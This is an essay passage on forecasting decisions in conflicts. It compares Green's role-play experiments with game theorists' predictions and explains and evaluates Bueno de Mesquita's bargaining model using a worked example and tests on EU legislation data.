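Critics suggested that game theory might suit other kinds of conflict better. Green looked for studies in which game theorists had made predictions about real conflicts, and chose three new cases of similar types. One was an employee's grievance over her pay grade, one was a takeover battle between two American telephone companies, and one was a 1975 dispute in which Syria's new dam reduced the flow of the Euphrates into Iraq. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, combines these with the earlier cases, leaving out Panalba:

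| Share of forecasts that were correct | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance sales through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee's grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
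| Euphrates water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Both the theorists and the students did better on the new conflicts than on the old ones, averaging 39% and 38% respectively. Each new conflict had only seven or eight forecasts from theorists, so neither the 0% nor the 75% means much alone. Adding Panalba back in would raise the theorists' overall average to 37%, against 31% for the students, so the evidence for any advantage still depends largely on Panalba.

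Role-playing beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen by chance about once in 256 times. The most common answer from role-playing was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists.

Eight conflicts is still a small sample, and Green concedes that he cannot show it is representative. Armstrong had asked game theorists to suggest suitable cases, without success.

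Another objection is that the theorists may have put in too little effort, since they were unpaid volunteers who spent nearly 40 minutes per conflict in the first study. Green replies that those who spent longer or had more experience were no more accurate. Nine of the 12 who answered a follow-up question also said more time would not have changed their predictions. But comparing 20 minutes with an hour shows little about how accurately a theorist could predict after a month with access to the people involved.

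The most serious objection is that the theorists may not have used game theory. Green had students rate the theorists' explanations from 0 to 10 for signs that they had applied it, and the average was 2.2. In 2005 he acknowledged that he had no evidence that any of them built a formal model. But he had defined the method from the start as whatever game theorists do when faced with a practical forecasting problem, and he asks why they would not have built models if models would have helped. That is a fair question for a client who wants a quick opinion, but it leaves open how well a carefully built model would have done.

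One theorist who declined to take part wrote that he could not identify a model without more information about the parties' preferences and institutions. Another said that the outcome depended on the players' psychology, and that his own work was helping one player act optimally. Gintis told Green that predicting individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". But outsiders can seldom get much better information about payoffs than Green provided, so a model that needs better information is of limited use for forecasting.

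In *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), a reply to his critics, Green argues that if game theory cannot forecast, its other uses may also be ill founded. This goes too far, because a bidder can learn from the theory to allow for the winner's curse without being able to predict a rival's bid. His argument is stronger for advice that depends on the other side responding in a particular way, such as telling a union that the employer will give in after a week.

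The evidence also comes mainly from two allies. Armstrong and his colleagues had collected most of the earlier role-play data, and he told Green that the journal would accept the first paper if Green answered the reviewers' concerns reasonably. He argues that the design favoured the theorists, because they volunteered and had a reputation to protect, but he too would like a believer in game theory to repeat the study.

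### Why acting out a conflict might work

Role-players take their aims from the role and find out what they will settle for as they argue with the other side, so nobody has to assign numbers to their payoffs. Role-playing can therefore capture anger, loyalty and misunderstanding without a theory of any of them. Hersh Shefrin, an economist who studies psychological biases, made a similar point in his comment on Green's first study. According to *behavioral decision making forecasting* (2014), a blog summary, he gave the example of an auction at Harvard Business School in which the second-highest bidder also had to pay, and bidding for a one-dollar bill reached $3.10.

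Gary Bolton argued that a researcher needs game theory to design a good role-play, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016). A designer does have to decide who the parties are and what they can do, which is part of specifying a game. But Green's role-plays did not require him to specify payoffs or a solution concept, which account for most of the difficulty in applying game theory.

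The interaction itself seems to matter. Green reports in *Role Thinking* that people who only imagined themselves in each party's position were right about a third of the time across nine conflicts, hardly better than chance. Expertise alone did not help much either. In his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green, 2003), he found that conflict experts who used no formal method were also right about a third of the time, while those who systematically compared the case with similar past conflicts were right 45% of the time.

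Role-playing also has weaknesses. For most of the conflicts, someone listed the options after the outcome was known, whereas a real forecaster has to list them without knowing the outcome. Managers may also reject the results. In 1999 the New Zealand electricity company Contact Energy had its executives role-play a new wholesale market. The executives ignored the results because they contradicted their beliefs about how competitors would behave. The company then tried game theory, which its trading manager called "no help at all", and later found that the role-play had been right.

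### Bueno de Mesquita's model

Unlike Green's volunteers, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita puts numbers into a formal model. For years outsiders had trouble checking the model because no publication described the whole procedure clearly. Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011) reconstructed the procedure from his published work in *Unravelling Bueno De Mesquita's group decision model*. Others can now examine the steps, but reproducing the model's arithmetic does not test its forecasts.

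The analyst first places the possible outcomes on a line. Experts then estimate three things for each actor: the position it favours, its influence, and how much it cares about the issue compared with others. Suppose that three ministries disagree about how many years to delay a pollution rule:

| | Preferred delay | Influence | Concern | Weight (influence × concern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment ministry | 2 years | 40 | 90% | 36 |
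| Finance ministry | 6 years | 80 | 30% | 24 |
| Industry ministry | 8 years | 50 | 80% | 40 |

The starting forecast is the position that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote with these weights. Here that is the weighted median, 6 years.

Next, the model calculates whether each actor would gain by challenging each of the others. In a contest between two positions, every actor supports the one nearer its own, in proportion to its weight and to how much nearer that position is. If the industry ministry challenges the finance ministry, its support for 8 years is 40 × 2 = 80. The other two ministries support 6 years with (36 + 24) × 2 = 120. The industry ministry's chance of winning is therefore 80/200, or 40%.

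But the finance ministry cares little about the issue and may not resist. The model treats its 30% concern as the probability that it will, which gives the industry ministry an overall chance of success of

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82

The expected utility of a challenge is the value of winning and the value of losing, each weighted by its probability, minus what the challenger expects from doing nothing. If a win would gain as much as a loss would take away, and doing nothing would change nothing, a challenge is worthwhile when its chance of success is above one half.

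The model also adjusts for each actor's willingness to take risks, which it infers from how exposed the actor's position is to challenges rather than from a guess about motives. According to *study war no more* (2009), the model assumes that people want a result close to their own position and credit for making or blocking the deal. Some would rather lose than give up their position, while others join whichever side seems likely to win.

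The model predicts what happens between two actors from each one's expected gain and its estimate of the other's. If both expect to gain from a fight, the model predicts a clash. If only one does, the other compromises or gives in. An actor with several offers accepts the one that requires the smallest change in its position. The model then repeats the process from the new positions until further bargaining brings too little gain. The winning position at that point is the forecast.

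### How accurate is it?

The best-known claim is that the model is right about 90% of the time. This claim goes back to Stanley Feder of the CIA, who reported on the agency's use of an early version called Policon in the 1980s. But Feder found that the agency's traditional analyses were also right about 90% of the time, so the figure by itself is no evidence that the model improves on its experts. He also found that the model's forecasts were more specific and hit what he called the bull's-eye twice as often, which would be valuable to a government.

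Public tests against other formulas are more informative because every formula can use the same inputs. *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* calls such comparisons "exceptionally rare" in political science. In 2006, Robert Thomson and colleagues published a large set of them, covering 162 disputed issues in European Union legislation. An average of the actors' positions, weighted by their influence and how much they cared about the issue, was among the most accurate forecasts. This average leaves out challenges, threats and rounds of bargaining, but it did better than a version of Bueno de Mesquita's model.

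One possible reason is that the inputs are guesses, and a formula that responds gradually to errors in them can forecast better than one that describes the bargaining in more detail. In the pollution example, the weighted average of the three positions is about 5.4 years. If the experts had rated the industry ministry's influence at 80 instead of 50, the average would rise only to 5.9, but the weighted median would jump from 6 years to 8. Modelling rounds of bargaining adds more thresholds at which a slightly different estimate turns a predicted compromise into a predicted clash.

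EU governments also try hard to reach agreements that everyone can accept, which favours any forecast near the middle. An average would be much less useful for Iraq and Syria, because there is no outcome halfway between bombing a dam and leaving it alone.

Bueno de Mesquita has since replaced the model with one in which players are unsure about one another and revise their beliefs as they bargain. The solution is an equilibrium of that game. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, reports that the new model beat its competitors in most tests on EU data, even though one important input hardly varied except in nine cases. That is better evidence than a list of successes for private clients, but it comes from the model's inventor. As Bochman (2024) points out in *Political Scenario Prediction Using Game theory*, the new version still depends on someone who can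 identify the actors, their influence, their positions and their beliefs about each other.

### Where the errors come from

Green's experiments cannot show whether the theorists misjudged the payoffs or used the wrong solution concept, because they wrote down neither.

The EU tests are more informative because the formulas used the same positions, influence and concern, so any difference in accuracy must come from the formulas themselves. The older model was less accurate than a weighted average, which counts against its account of bargaining, at least when experts supply inputs of that quality. Better estimates of the parties' aims might have reversed the result, but to find out, researchers would have to rerun the same model with inputs from people who knew the parties better.

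The EU tests also don't show whether a formula adds anything to what its experts already know. Someone who can say what every government wants, how strongly it cares and how much influence it has may already have a good idea of the outcome. Bueno de Mesquita argues that experts accumulate facts without necessarily having good judgement, so a model should draw the conclusions for them. He also welcomes forecasting tournaments as a way to improve his method, according to Cato Unbound's *Forecasting Tournaments Should Cast a Wider Net* (2011). In the same magazine's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), the journalist Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasts, call his arguments and those of their other commentators reasonable and testable. In a fair test, the same experts would record both their inputs and their own forecasts before the outcome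 was known. Researchers could then compare those forecasts with the model's and with a weighted average.
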